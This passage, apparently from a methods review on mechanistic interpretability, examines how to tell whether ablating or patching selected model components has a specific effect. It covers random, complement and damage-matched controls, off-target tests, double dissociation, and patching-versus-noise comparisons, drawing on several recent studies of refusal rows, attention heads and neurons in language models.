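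Three random sets are very few for a significance test, though the gaps are far larger than the differences among the sets. A bigger limitation is that Eswar and colleagues ran this control for only one selector on one model. They also chose the combination of λ and number of rows that gave the highest refusal rate, out of up to 36, and used the same setting for the controls. Neighbouring settings came within 0.1 to 0.2 of the best, so this tuning could explain part of the gaps but not most of them.

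### Were the random models still writing sentences?

The λ term makes LRP's selection avoid rows that matter for ordinary language, but the random sets can include them. Intervening on the random rows might therefore have reduced refusals just by breaking the model, since a model that produces gibberish doesn't refuse anything.

The audit gives no perplexities for these control models. The closest evidence comes from its random selector, which also zeroed rows in the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B but did not copy LRP's layer counts:

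| Rows zeroed | Perplexity | General knowledge test | School maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.0% | 51.0% |
| LRP's, 2% (hate) | 13 | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| Random, 1% (adult) | 16 | 53.3% | 1.0% |
| Random, 2% (medical) | 32 | 25.4% | 0.0% |

The knowledge test has four options per question, so 25.4% is about chance. A model with a perplexity of 32 can probably still write sentences, but at 2%, intervening on random rows did far more general damage than intervening on LRP's. The controls in the refusal test may have been damaged somewhat less, because most of LRP's rows are in the first two feed-forward matrices and the rows most critical for language are concentrated in the third.

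For the 10% used with medical and legal prompts, the only evidence comes from the base model (the version before instruction tuning), where zeroing a random 10% of rows gave a perplexity above 20,000. If the control models were similarly damaged, their refusal rates of 0.003 and 0.005 show only that they could no longer write a refusal. Eswar and colleagues conclude from the medical result that nearly all of the 0.768 is due to which rows LRP picked. The medical gap is the largest in the table, but it is probably the weakest evidence. LRP's medical selection also reduced the maths score to zero and the knowledge score to 22.9%, although the model still refused few benign prompts.

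The adult result is the most convincing of the five. With only 1% of the rows zeroed, the random selector's perplexity was close to LRP's, but the refusal rates were 0.498 and 0.043.

In the second test, Eswar and colleagues also selected rows by mean activation instead of the contrast between harmful and benign prompts, while still protecting language rows. The model's perplexity was 13, the same as for LRP, and its knowledge score fell by a similar amount. Refusals on hate prompts fell from 0.488 to 0.124. So a model can remain fluent but lose refusals when it loses rows chosen without regard to refusal. This result only partly replaces the missing control, because the rows were more active than average, lay at other depths and made up only 0.5% of the model. The best control would be the same procedure with the harmful and benign labels shuffled, which would keep the language protection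 and remove only the information about refusal.

The sign of the random effect isn't the same in every model. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the random selector increased refusals in all five domains, for example from 0.314 to 0.440 on crime. Eswar and colleagues report the random selector at its most favourable setting, which may explain some of that increase. IG's rows reached 0.882 on the same prompts, so most of IG's increase was still specific to the selector. However, an increase in refusals doesn't by itself prove that a disturbance was specific.

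### Two sets of rows that both work

LRP and IG both produced models that refuse much more often, yet they mostly picked different rows. Eswar and colleagues measured the overlap between their top 1% of rows with the Jaccard index, the number of rows in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was between 3% and 6% in every model and domain. An index of 5% means that each set shares about 9.5% of its rows with the other, and the full range corresponds to about 6% to 11%. Two random sets of the same size would share 1% on average. Eswar and colleagues read the index as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, which understates the overlap because the denominator counts rows from both sets.

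Even so, around 90% of the rows in each set are different. Selector specificity therefore doesn't imply uniqueness, since LRP's rows can beat random rows by a wide margin while another set works equally well. It also doesn't imply necessity, because the behaviour might change in the same way without those rows. Eswar and colleagues call a selector faithful only if its rows are sufficient and layer-matched random rows fail, and they say that treating the top rows as *the* mechanism requires a stronger test.

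The conclusion that refusal "lives in a redundant subspace" goes further than the evidence. For hate prompts on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the two top-1% sets have about 1,500 rows in common, and those rows might account for most of the effect in both. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would test this, but the audit does not include that comparison. The masks also differed in size, with LRP's zeroing 2% of the rows and IG's 0.5%.

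A simpler explanation might also account for the result. If many rows each push the model slightly towards "Sure", any selector that finds enough of them will tip the first word towards a refusal. The result would then show that compliance has many small contributors, but not much about how the model represents refusal.

The two selectors agree far more on ordinary language. At 30%, their lists of dispensable rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B have a Jaccard index of about 0.5, so each shares about two-thirds of its rows with the other. Eswar and colleagues zeroed only the rows that were on LRP's list but not IG's, and got a perplexity of 28, compared with 66 for Consensus-2. They concluded that the rows on which the selectors disagree carry the stronger causal signal. But those rows should make up only about 10% of the model, unless other rows were added to the mask, and at 10% Consensus-2 had a lower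 perplexity of 16. Zeroing the rows on both lists gave a perplexity of 10.7, almost that of the intact model, though there should be about twice as many of them. Agreement between the selectors therefore seems to be the better sign that a row is dispensable.

Neither selector was best everywhere. IG produced more refusals than LRP in nine of the ten domain-model combinations for the two smaller LLaMA models, but in only five of ten for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Success in the first test didn't predict success in the second. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, LRP was better than IG at finding dispensable rows at every rate up to 30%, but the rows IG selected produced more refusals in four of the five domains. A researcher who picks a selector on general grounds may therefore pick the wrong one for a particular behaviour.

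### Intervening on everything that was not selected

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the complement of the selected set as a control, which the audit lacks. They studied prompts in which the system message (set by the developer) conflicts with the user's message, for example when one asks for an answer in English and the other asks for French. Models are supposed to follow the system message but often don't.

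For each head, Zeng and colleagues calculated how much the system message and the user's message each added to the logit of the model's first output token. They counted only what the head wrote directly to the output, ignoring effects through later layers. They selected the heads through which the user's message added more than the system message, then multiplied the vectors these heads read from the system message by 3.5 and those from the user's message by 0.25.

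They repeated the intervention on other sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over four prompt formats, the results were:

| Heads changed | Follows the system message | Repetitive, degenerate output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – |
| Selected by direct contribution | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient times activation | 82.4% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| A random half of all heads | 61.6% | 0.35% |
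| All heads except the selected ones | 9.8% | 0.38% |

Changing all the unselected heads had almost no effect on which message the model followed. It did make degenerate output more common, so the change was strong enough to affect the model's output. A complement control can be stronger than a few random sets because it covers every unselected head at once, but helpful and harmful effects within the complement may cancel out.

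This complement, however, consists of heads through which the system message supports the model's original answer at least as much as the user's message does. Amplifying the system message in these heads will often reinforce that answer, which is wrong, so the selection rule itself produces part of the contrast.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how many heads the complement contains. In this model, four heads share each set of stored vectors, and Zeng and colleagues changed a set if any of its four heads qualified. If half of all heads qualified independently of each other, about 94% of the sets would change, and a null result from a complement of only 6% would be unsurprising.

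The random half is a poor control for a different reason. On average it contains half of the selected heads, so its score of 61.6% mostly reflects what those heads do. It achieved about 72% of the improvement from the full selection, which suggests that the selected heads overlap in function or that the effect begins to level off. Changing all the heads produced as much obedience to the system message as changing only the selected ones, so the benefit of selection in this case is fewer degenerate outputs.

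Because the gradient-based selector did as well as the direct one, Zeng and colleagues infer that both find essentially the same heads. LRP and IG show that equal performance doesn't establish this. The gradient-based and direct scores are closely related, so the overlap may well be high, but only a count of shared heads would confirm it.

### A benchmark for locating components

Each of these comparisons uses its own tasks and interventions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fixes the models, the tasks and the replacement inputs so that researchers can compare methods. In one of its two tracks, a method ranks a model's components or the connections between them. The evaluator keeps the highest-ranked part, called a circuit, and replaces everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt, such as one with different names. The circuit's faithfulness is the share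 of the model's normal performance that it recovers.

This resembles the LeRF half of the audit, which also removes what a selector ranks lowest, but it avoids some of the problems. The score is the area under the curve of performance across many circuit sizes, so it does not depend on a single cutoff such as 30%. A second score uses the distance between the curve and full performance, so it also penalises circuits that outperform the whole model. Replacing activations with those from a similar prompt should also cause less generic damage than zeroing them.

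Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best at locating circuits in *MIB*. This agrees with the audit, where gradient-related selectors beat those based on weights and activations, but the *MIB* result is more persuasive because its intervention is gentler than the audit's. The BlackboxNLP workshop later used the benchmark for a public competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), and its leaderboard is still open to new methods.

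A high score shows that one ranking is better than another, but part of the advantage could come from choosing the right layers, as it did for LRP. An entrant could check this by shuffling a method's ranking within each layer and scoring the result. If the shuffled version scored nearly as high, the method would have located the relevant layers but not the components within them.

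## Whether the damage is confined to the target behaviour

Intervening on a set of components may damage the target behaviour more than intervening on any matched control, but still damage other behaviours as much as the target. To check this, researchers repeat the intervention on a comparison task, where performance should fall much less if the components have a specific role in the target behaviour.

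### The off-target test

Write E_target(S) for the harm that intervening on the set S does to the target task, and E_comparison(S) for the harm to the comparison task. The off-target statistic is the difference:

T(S) = E_target(S) − E_comparison(S)

Random sets may also harm the target more than the comparison task, so a positive T(S) is not enough. The researcher therefore calculates T(C) for many random sets C and counts how many of these values are at least as large as T(S).

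Huang used simple sums, such as "Q: 7+5=", as the comparison for the copying task. In GPT-2 small, T(S) for the five selected heads was 0.139 nats. The random sets averaged 0.011, and the middle 90% fell between −0.130 and 0.163, so 0.139 is within their usual range (p = 0.078).

Huang also committed in advance to one larger run with 500 examples per task instead of 200, and to reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run T(S) fell to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274.

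The harm to arithmetic can also be worked out from the published figures. Intervening on the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on the copying task, so it must have lowered that of the right sum by 0.273 nats. For random heads, the drops were 0.029 nats on copying and about 0.018 on arithmetic. The selected heads did about 14 times as much damage as random heads on copying and about 15 times as much on arithmetic. On this evidence, the selected heads matter for many kinds of text, including copying.

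The result was different in DistilGPT2, where T(S) was 0.492 against an average of 0.023 for random sets, and no random set scored as high (p = 0.001). The selected heads did about seven times as much damage as random heads on copying but less than twice as much on arithmetic. This is good evidence that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic. Huang tried only one comparison task, so they might still matter for grammar or factual recall.

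The random sets in this test came from anywhere in the model. Layer-matched sets would have been a better control and would have needed no further runs.

### Floors and ceilings

If Huang had measured accuracy instead of log-probability, E_comparison would be zero for every set of heads, because GPT-2 small's arithmetic accuracy is already at its floor of 0.0%. T(S) would then equal the whole drop in copying accuracy, so any set that harmed copying at all would appear specific to copying.

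Copying has the opposite problem, because GPT-2 starts at 99.5% accuracy. Accuracy this close to the ceiling can reveal severe damage, but it misses damage that leaves the right word as the most likely one. For example, if an ablation lowers the right word's probability from 0.44 to 0.29 and the best alternative has a probability of 0.10, the answer is still correct.

Log-probability can show harm in both cases. But its average on arithmetic was −7.44 nats, a probability of about 0.0006, so GPT-2 isn't doing the sums. The log-probability of the right answer probably depends mostly on how strongly the model expects a number after the equals sign, so a fall in it indicates general damage rather than lost arithmetic. A comparison task that the model can do would test more directly whether another ability survives.

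A model that breaks down completely can also score zero for particular symptoms. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tests models with disabled weights for signs of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Zeroing one group of feed-forward weights in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma-3-1B-IT cut the average reply length from 27.4 to 1.0. These replies scored zero for perseveration (getting stuck on the same words), compared with 0.017 after zeroing the same number of random weights. Replies this short have no room for repetition, so the zero does not show that zeroing the chosen weights doesn't cause perseveration.

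### Mass action and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. The psychologist Karl Lashley held that the loss of a complex function such as memory depends on how much of the brain an injury destroys, not on which part, a principle he called mass action. Generic disruption is a similar idea applied to networks, except that the depth of the damage can matter as well as the amount.

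The standard evidence against mass action is a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the usual example. Damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech but largely spares its comprehension, and damage to Wernicke's area does the reverse.

A single dissociation, in which one lesion harms production but not comprehension, is weaker evidence. Production might simply be the more delicate ability, the first to fail after any injury. A double dissociation rules this out. Suppose that each lesion causes some total amount of damage D, and that the harm to each ability increases with D:

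harm to production = f(D)

harm to comprehension = g(D)

If lesion A harms production more than lesion B does, then D must be larger for A, so A must also harm comprehension at least as much as B does. If B instead harms comprehension more, no single quantity D can explain both results. This holds for any increasing functions f and g, so the two tasks need not be equally difficult.

Schmidt and Biafora (2023) make this argument about measures of visual awareness in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*. They add that a double dissociation does not require either measure to show zero effect, which is hard to establish. In a language model, intervening on one set of heads might lower accuracy on capitals by 40 points and on arithmetic by 5, while intervening on another set lowers them by 10 and 30. Both interventions harm both tasks, but generic disruption that varies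 only in overall strength can't produce this pattern.

A single process can produce a double dissociation if it helps one task and hinders the other. For example, if a model had a single level of caution, raising it would improve the model's refusals of harmful requests and worsen its answers to harmless ones. Two interventions that moved caution in opposite directions would then produce a double dissociation. Kadlec and van Rooij discuss a stronger pattern that Dunn and Kirsner proposed, the reversed association, which is enough to infer at least two processes. In this pattern, performance on the two tasks changes in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others.

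A double dissociation can rule out a single cause without showing that the two abilities have separate parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* tested the inference to separate parts by systematically damaging a simple electrical system. It argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that they can also arise in distributed networks with no separable components. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence of task specificity but weak evidence that the selected components form a self-contained mechanism.

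The two sets of components can also overlap heavily. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for lesions of attention heads that reproduce particular types of aphasia. Across 13 comparisons, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. In one Pythia model, the Wernicke lesion was a single head, which was also in the 578-head Broca lesion. Any difference between the effects of those two lesions must come from the other 577 heads, and it could reflect the amount of damage as well as its location.

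Neuropsychologists also compare a patient's difference between two tasks with the same difference in healthy people, which is a counterpart to comparing T(S) with T(C). *Wanted* (2003) warns against treating the average and standard deviation of a small control sample as exact, and uses t-distributions instead. With ten controls, a set two standard deviations above their average has a one-sided p-value of 0.023 under a normal distribution but roughly 0.04 under the t-distribution. Both figures assume normally distributed controls, so neither suits long-tailed controls like Wilam's.

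### Ninety neurons that every benchmark depends on

A selected set can be highly unusual without being specific to any task. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are very active whatever the model is doing, counting each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. They recorded every neuron's average activation while the model wrote its answer to each of four prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and multilingual problems. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their block on all four prompts, and zeroed more and more of these, starting with the most active, until the model collapsed.

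In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this took 90 neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. These are the results for those "keystone" neurons and for random ones:

| Neurons zeroed | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Multilingual maths (MGSM) | Coding (EvalPlus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
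| 144,064 random (10%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of neurons matters, since bringing all four scores to zero took about 1,600 times as many random neurons. Lashley's principle fails here in one respect, because a small lesion in the right place does as much damage as a much larger one elsewhere. But the damage covers every benchmark, so the neurons have no specific role in mathematics or coding. A researcher who tested only mathematics could easily have mistaken them for mathematics neurons.

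*Criterion I3 — Specificity*, part of a set of standards for interpretability claims, calls a component that many computations pass through a "hub". Under this standard, a study that reports no comparison has not met the specificity requirement and should say so.

The off-target statistic is uninformative once every score is zero. MGSM lost 79.2 points and MATH-500 lost 49.6, but the 29.6-point difference reflects only their different starting scores. A score of 0% on MMLU is also well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the damaged model was probably failing to give a readable answer.

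In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the 126 keystone neurons also reduced all four benchmark scores to zero, but perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. Zeroing random neurons raised it to 17.2. The model could still predict the next word of a given text fairly well. All four benchmarks require it to write its own answer, where an early mistake can spoil the rest, so the zero scores may reflect this shared requirement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose from 11.8 to 522, so the damage extended to ordinary text as well.

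Ji and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Zeroing the same number of neurons with large weights did not cause a complete collapse, although it cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH-500 score from 74.8% to 10.8%. Replacing the keystone activations in Llama with their average over a response still reduced every score to zero, so the collapse doesn't depend on setting large values to zero. They did not compare the keystone neurons with neurons that were equally active but only on one or two prompts. That control would show whether the collapse depends on neurons being active on every prompt or only on how active they are.

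### Lesions in four cognitive domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based selector and found much narrower damage. They tested six models (24 to 123 billion parameters) on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in every domain, so floor and ceiling effects are unlikely to explain differences between domains.

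Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching to rank the feed-forward neurons and selected 0.1% of those that supported the right answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. They then intervened on these neurons while the model did a different task. For example, they might test neurons selected for a task about Python loops on addition. While the model processed "86 + 15 =", they gave each selected neuron the activation it has on "86 + 16 =".

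On average this lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. To see whether the pattern depended on the type of intervention, Han and colleagues also tried mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. In each cell below, the first number is the loss on other tasks in the neurons' own domain and the second is the loss on tasks in other domains, in percentage points:

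| Domain of the neurons | Six models, patching | Qwen2.5-32B, patching | Qwen2.5-32B, mean ablation | Qwen2.5-32B, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 / 0.5 | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.0 / 3.0 | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical | 16.0 / 4.1 | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 7.9 / 2.0 | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

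The loss is larger within the domain than outside it in every cell. But most of the patching loss comes from misleading the model (spoofing) rather than from removing the neurons, since mean ablation caused only about an eighth to a third as much loss within each domain. Without its physical reasoning neurons, Qwen2.5-32B lost less than 2 points on other physical tasks.

Patching also makes the small losses in other domains less informative. If a language neuron has the same activation on "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", patching it changes nothing, even if the model needs it for addition. Mean and zero ablation don't have this weakness, and they lower performance in other domains by less than 1 point. So the damage really is narrow, at least when the selected set is this small.

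The headline figure of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, because it is an average over pairs of tasks and the 20 formal tasks make up 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. If the four domains count equally, the average is about 19 points. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and some of these are the same type of sum in digits and in words, so it is not surprising that they share neurons. The result for social reasoning is much weaker and was not significant across the six models (p = 0.074).

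Han and colleagues report no random-neuron control and instead compare each domain's neurons with those of other domains. This comparison is stricter in one respect, because the same selector found both groups and both matter for some domain. It also allows a double dissociation. Language tasks lost 20.4 points when language neurons were lesioned and 0.4 when other domains' neurons were, while formal tasks lost 32.0 points from lesions to their own neurons and 1.9 from lesions to others. If one domain were simply more delicate, it would have lost the most under every lesion, which did not happen. A random-neuron control would still help show whether the losses of 2 to 4 points in other domains exceed generic disruption.

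The damage spreads beyond the target domain as more neurons are selected. With the top 0.05% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the average loss across the four domains was 15.0 points within the target domain and 1.2 outside it. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6. Because the same ranking can give a narrow or a broad effect, a claim of task specificity should include the size of the selected set.

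### When the target is the more fragile task

A target task that fails easily can make uniform damage look specific. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the correct answer's logit is higher by 10 on an easy task and by 2 on a hard one. An intervention that reduces both gaps by 5 lowers the correct answer's log-probability by only 0.007 nats on the easy task. On the hard task, the drop is 2.9 nats, and the wrong answer now has the higher logit. Log-probability avoids the floor in accuracy, but it does not make tasks comparable. Measuring the difference between the two logits would show the same drop of 5 on both tasks.

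The random ablations in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* show how large this effect can be in a real model. Ji and colleagues zeroed increasing shares of random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Random neurons zeroed | MMLU | MATH-500 | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| 0.3% | 69.8% | 40.4% | 12.3 |
| 0.6% | 57.9% | 22.0% | 14.9 |
| 0.8% | 51.8% | 10.6% | 15.6 |
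| 3% | 21.4% | 0% | 142 |

At 0.8%, the mathematics score fell 39.0 points and the general knowledge score fell 19.5, even though the neurons were chosen at random. If a selector had chosen them, the same result would look like reasonable evidence that they specialise in mathematics.

Comparing T(S) with random sets of the same size does not always solve this. Suppose a selector finds 90 neurons that do as much damage as 11,392 random neurons (0.8% of the model), giving a T(S) of 19.5 points. Random sets of 90 neurons do almost no damage, so T(C) would be close to zero and the selected set would pass easily. Yet all of T(S) could come from the fragility of mathematics, in which case the selected neurons would be powerful, like the keystone neurons, but not specific to mathematics.

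The controls therefore need to match the amount of damage as well as the number of components. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends this after one of its own lesions greatly increased perplexity, leaving it unclear whether the effect was specific. It proposes varying the share of parameters removed and adding controls that degrade language modelling equally but remove different parameters.

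For the mathematics example, the researcher would enlarge the random sets until they lowered MMLU as far as the selected set does, then compare the MATH-500 scores. If the selected set lowers MMLU to about 52% and MATH-500 to about 11%, it matches the random sets, so there is no evidence of specificity. If it lowers MATH-500 to 11% but leaves MMLU at 70%, no result in the table is close to that pair of scores. A very large random set may disturb a model differently from a small selected one, so it is best to try several sizes.

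Researchers who study the brain with magnetic pulses have the same difficulty. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* lists unequal sensitivity among the confounds that remain after adding a comparison task. Han and colleagues achieved similar accuracy before the intervention, which is a sensible start but does not guarantee similar fragility. When Ji and colleagues zeroed 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 fell from 94.2% to 63.8%, while MGSM, which started lower at 84.2%, rose slightly. MATH-500 problems are harder and usually need longer solutions, which may give errors more chance to build up, but with only one reported figure, the drop could also be specific to that random set.

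Measuring fragility is therefore better than inferring it from accuracy. Before testing the selected set, a researcher can run random ablations of several sizes on several candidate tasks and choose those that decline at about the same rate as the target. The tasks should also require similar answers, because a model may still give correct single-letter answers after damage that prevents it from writing a page of correct working. Including one task that declines faster than the target is also useful. If an intervention destroys performance on the target but not on that task, fragility can't explain the difference.

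## Replacing what a component carries instead of removing it

In the example about capitals, removing the selected heads does the same damage whether they carry the country's name or only a signal that the answer should be a capital. A researcher can distinguish these cases with a content test, which checks for a particular new answer. If the heads carry the country, patching a prompt about Japan should raise the logit for Paris when the donor (the prompt that supplies the replacement) is about France, and the logit for Cairo when it is about Egypt. Generic disruption may lower the logit for Tokyo, but it is unlikely to favour the donor country's capital each time the donor changes.

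Recording the logits of only two answers weakens the test. Suppose the logit for Paris minus the logit for Tokyo is −8 in the intact model. Damage that makes the two logits equal raises the difference to 0, which could look like a partly successful transfer. Replacing the activation with random noise of the same size shows how much of the change any replacement would cause.

### Real donors against random noise

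Dahiya and Blondin used this noise control in the early Pythia models that prefer the repeated name. In a prompt such as "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to", they replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model. The replacement came either from a matched prompt with "Alice" in that position or from Gaussian noise, which they drew afresh for each prompt and layer and rescaled to the length of the original state. These are Mary's logit minus John's, with the change from the intact model in brackets:

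| Stage of training | Intact model | State from matched prompt | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, at lowest accuracy | −0.753 | +0.200 (+0.953) | +0.167 (+0.920) |
| End | +3.790 | −0.333 (−4.123) | −0.336 (−4.126) |

The real state and the noise also had almost the same effect at the end of training, so the donor's content made little difference at either stage. Without the noise for comparison, a researcher could have concluded that the early model improved because it received information about a name that does not repeat.

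All four results after replacement are fairly close to zero, so replacing the state seems to remove most of the model's preference between the two names. The change is positive early and negative later because the intact model first prefers John and later Mary.

However, the measure doesn't include Alice's logit, which the donor state may have raised. The experiment therefore shows only that the donor's content hardly affects the choice between Mary and John.

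The position of the noise matters much more. Noise at John's first mention changed the logit difference by +2.152 early in training and +2.079 at the end. Noise at Mary's name changed it by −3.536 early in training and −9.063 at the end. The sign reversed only at John's second mention.

Dahiya and Blondin also put noise at the token right after John's first mention, as a control. The changes were −0.815 early in training and −4.450 at the end, when noise at the second mention did slightly less harm (−4.126). That late drop is therefore weak evidence that the second mention has a special role, though the control may be a poor one because its token may hold information about the name before it. The early improvement from noise at the second mention is better evidence, because noise at the control position had the opposite effect.

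### Swapping the name that the heads copy

The name-swap test changes much less of the model's state. A token's value vector is the information that an attention head can take from that token. Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors that their selected heads read at the repeated name's first mention. The new vectors came from a prompt with a different name at the first mention and the same name at the second. They ran each swap in both directions, so a general preference for one name could not produce the result.

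| Pythia model | Substituted name's logit | Repeated name's logit | Three-name measure | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 160M | +2.257 | −2.025 | +0.972 | 21 |
| Separately trained 160M | +0.550 | −0.478 | +0.412 | 12 |
| Official 410M | +0.754 | −0.732 | +0.596 | 17 |
| Official 1B | +0.417 | −0.364 | +0.212 | 22 |

All figures except the number of heads are changes caused by the swap. In every model, the substituted name gained about as much as the repeated name lost. Generic damage could explain the loss, but it is unlikely to produce a matching gain for the substituted name. The 95% interval for the official 160M model's +0.972 is 0.806 to 1.137, and the intervals for the other models are also above zero.

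This is good evidence that the heads carry the name's identity. It doesn't rule out that other heads carry it too, because the comparison with 200 feature-matched control sets used removal, not the name swap. The evidence is also in shifted logits rather than changed answers. At this stage of training, the 160M model's most likely next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts.

A removal test needs a replacement without specific content. If Dahiya and Blondin had replaced the heads' outputs with those from a single other prompt, they might have inserted a competing name. John's score could then have fallen relative to that name's even if the original outputs did no harm. Their removal test therefore used averages over prompts with many different names.

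### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether heads that matter for a computation can carry it into another prompt. The study uses instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks cover arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times, with factual recall as a control.

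Quirke began with necessity, zeroing each head in turn and scoring it by

harm to the target task − largest harm to any other task

Harm here means the drop in the right answer's log-probability. For each model and task, Quirke then built a set of five from the highest-scoring heads. Quirke calls 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task cleanly selective. Another two harmed the target but also did broad damage, and the other three failed the criterion.

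The count of 13 is somewhat generous. Quirke counts Llama's heads for dates as clean, although disabling them lowered the log-probability by 1.206 nats on dates and by 0.721 on another task. Mistral's heads for number properties count as broad, although disabling them did proportionally less harm to other tasks, at most 0.240 nats compared with 0.543 on the target.

A later check on Qwen's arithmetic heads also weakens one of the clean results. Disabling the most important of these heads turned 9.2% of arithmetic answers from right to wrong, but it also did so for up to 10.0% of answers on a control task. Disabling the selected heads still did unusually large damage compared with disabling random sets in every combination Quirke checked this way.

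Quirke tested decodability with a classifier that assigns an activation to the task with the nearest average activation. The classifier identified the task from the five heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the tasks as well or better. Task information is therefore readable in many places, and finding it in the selected heads is weak evidence about their role.

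In the reversal test, Quirke zeroed the heads and then restored their normal activations, either only while the model processed the prompt or only while it produced the answer. In Qwen, one head in the first layer matters for clock times. Restoring it during the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% during the answer. The head's contribution is therefore needed before the model starts answering, as one would expect if it helped select the operation.

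The transfer test moved the heads' activations from a source prompt to a target prompt that needs a different operation. For example, the source might ask what time it is three hours after 2:00, and the target three hours before 2:00. If the heads carry "add", the model's answer should move from 11:00 towards 5:00. Quirke counted a transfer as successful only if it changed which answer ranked highest and had a larger effect than matched controls. One control used a source with the same operation as the target, and another used a source with the same answer but a different operation.

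These are the results for the heads and sets of heads whose damage Quirke could mostly repair during the prompt:

| Model and task | Heads moved | Damage repaired during the prompt | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 1 (layer 0) | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | 1 (layer 0) | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 1 (layer 8) | 95% | −0.210 |
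| Llama, comparison | 1 (layer 6) | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 1 (layer 25) | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | 5 | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | 1 (layer 8) | 95% | +0.126 |
| Mistral, comparison | 5 | 83% | +0.088 |

None of the patches transferred the operation. Five had almost no effect or moved the score the wrong way. In Qwen, the source answer gained 1.209 nats, but patching from a source prompt with the same operation as the target produced a larger gain of 1.338 nats. Scores for impossible answers in the right format also rose, so the patch transferred something general about the source prompt rather than the operation "add".

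In Mistral, too, the controls had effects at least as large as the interventions they were testing. Moving the single head raised the source answer relative to the correct one by 0.236 nats, and by 0.279 nats when the source contained the same comparison. Moving all five heads lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%, and moving them from a source with the same answer lowered it from 72.5% to 60.0%.

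### Why the transfers failed

The simplest explanation is that these heads maintain context that the model needs but do not carry the operation. However, a head could carry "add" and be outweighed by the heads that Quirke left unchanged, because all of those can still use the word "before" in the target prompt.

Quirke's positive controls show that this is possible. They used a function vector, which is a direction averaged from worked examples of a task. Adding this vector can make a model do the task when the prompt does not specify one. On such prompts, it raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the rate stayed at zero. A vector known to carry a task therefore also failed to override an instruction, which the transfer test requires.

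In at least one small model, an intervention can override the stored operation. Quirke trained three copies of a two-layer transformer to add and subtract modulo 10. One copy stored the operation in a compact form, and adding a direction for the other operation raised the share of answers that switched to that operation from 4% to 94%. The strongest random direction of the same length reached 33%. The other two copies had no compact form of the operation, so the method could not be tested on them.

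Quirke also intervened on a direction instead of heads. In Qwen, a classifier could easily detect whether the bracket in (a ± b) × c contained a plus or a minus. Adding the direction that separates the two cases never produced the answer for the other operation in 32 trials each way. The 95% interval for the success rate extends to 10.9%, which rules out a large effect but not a small one. One of the two null results is weaker evidence because adding the direction that way hardly changed the output at all.

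The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and many of its results have no confidence intervals. Quirke seems right to conclude only that necessity, decodability and reversal do not imply transfer, leaving open whether any component carries the operation.

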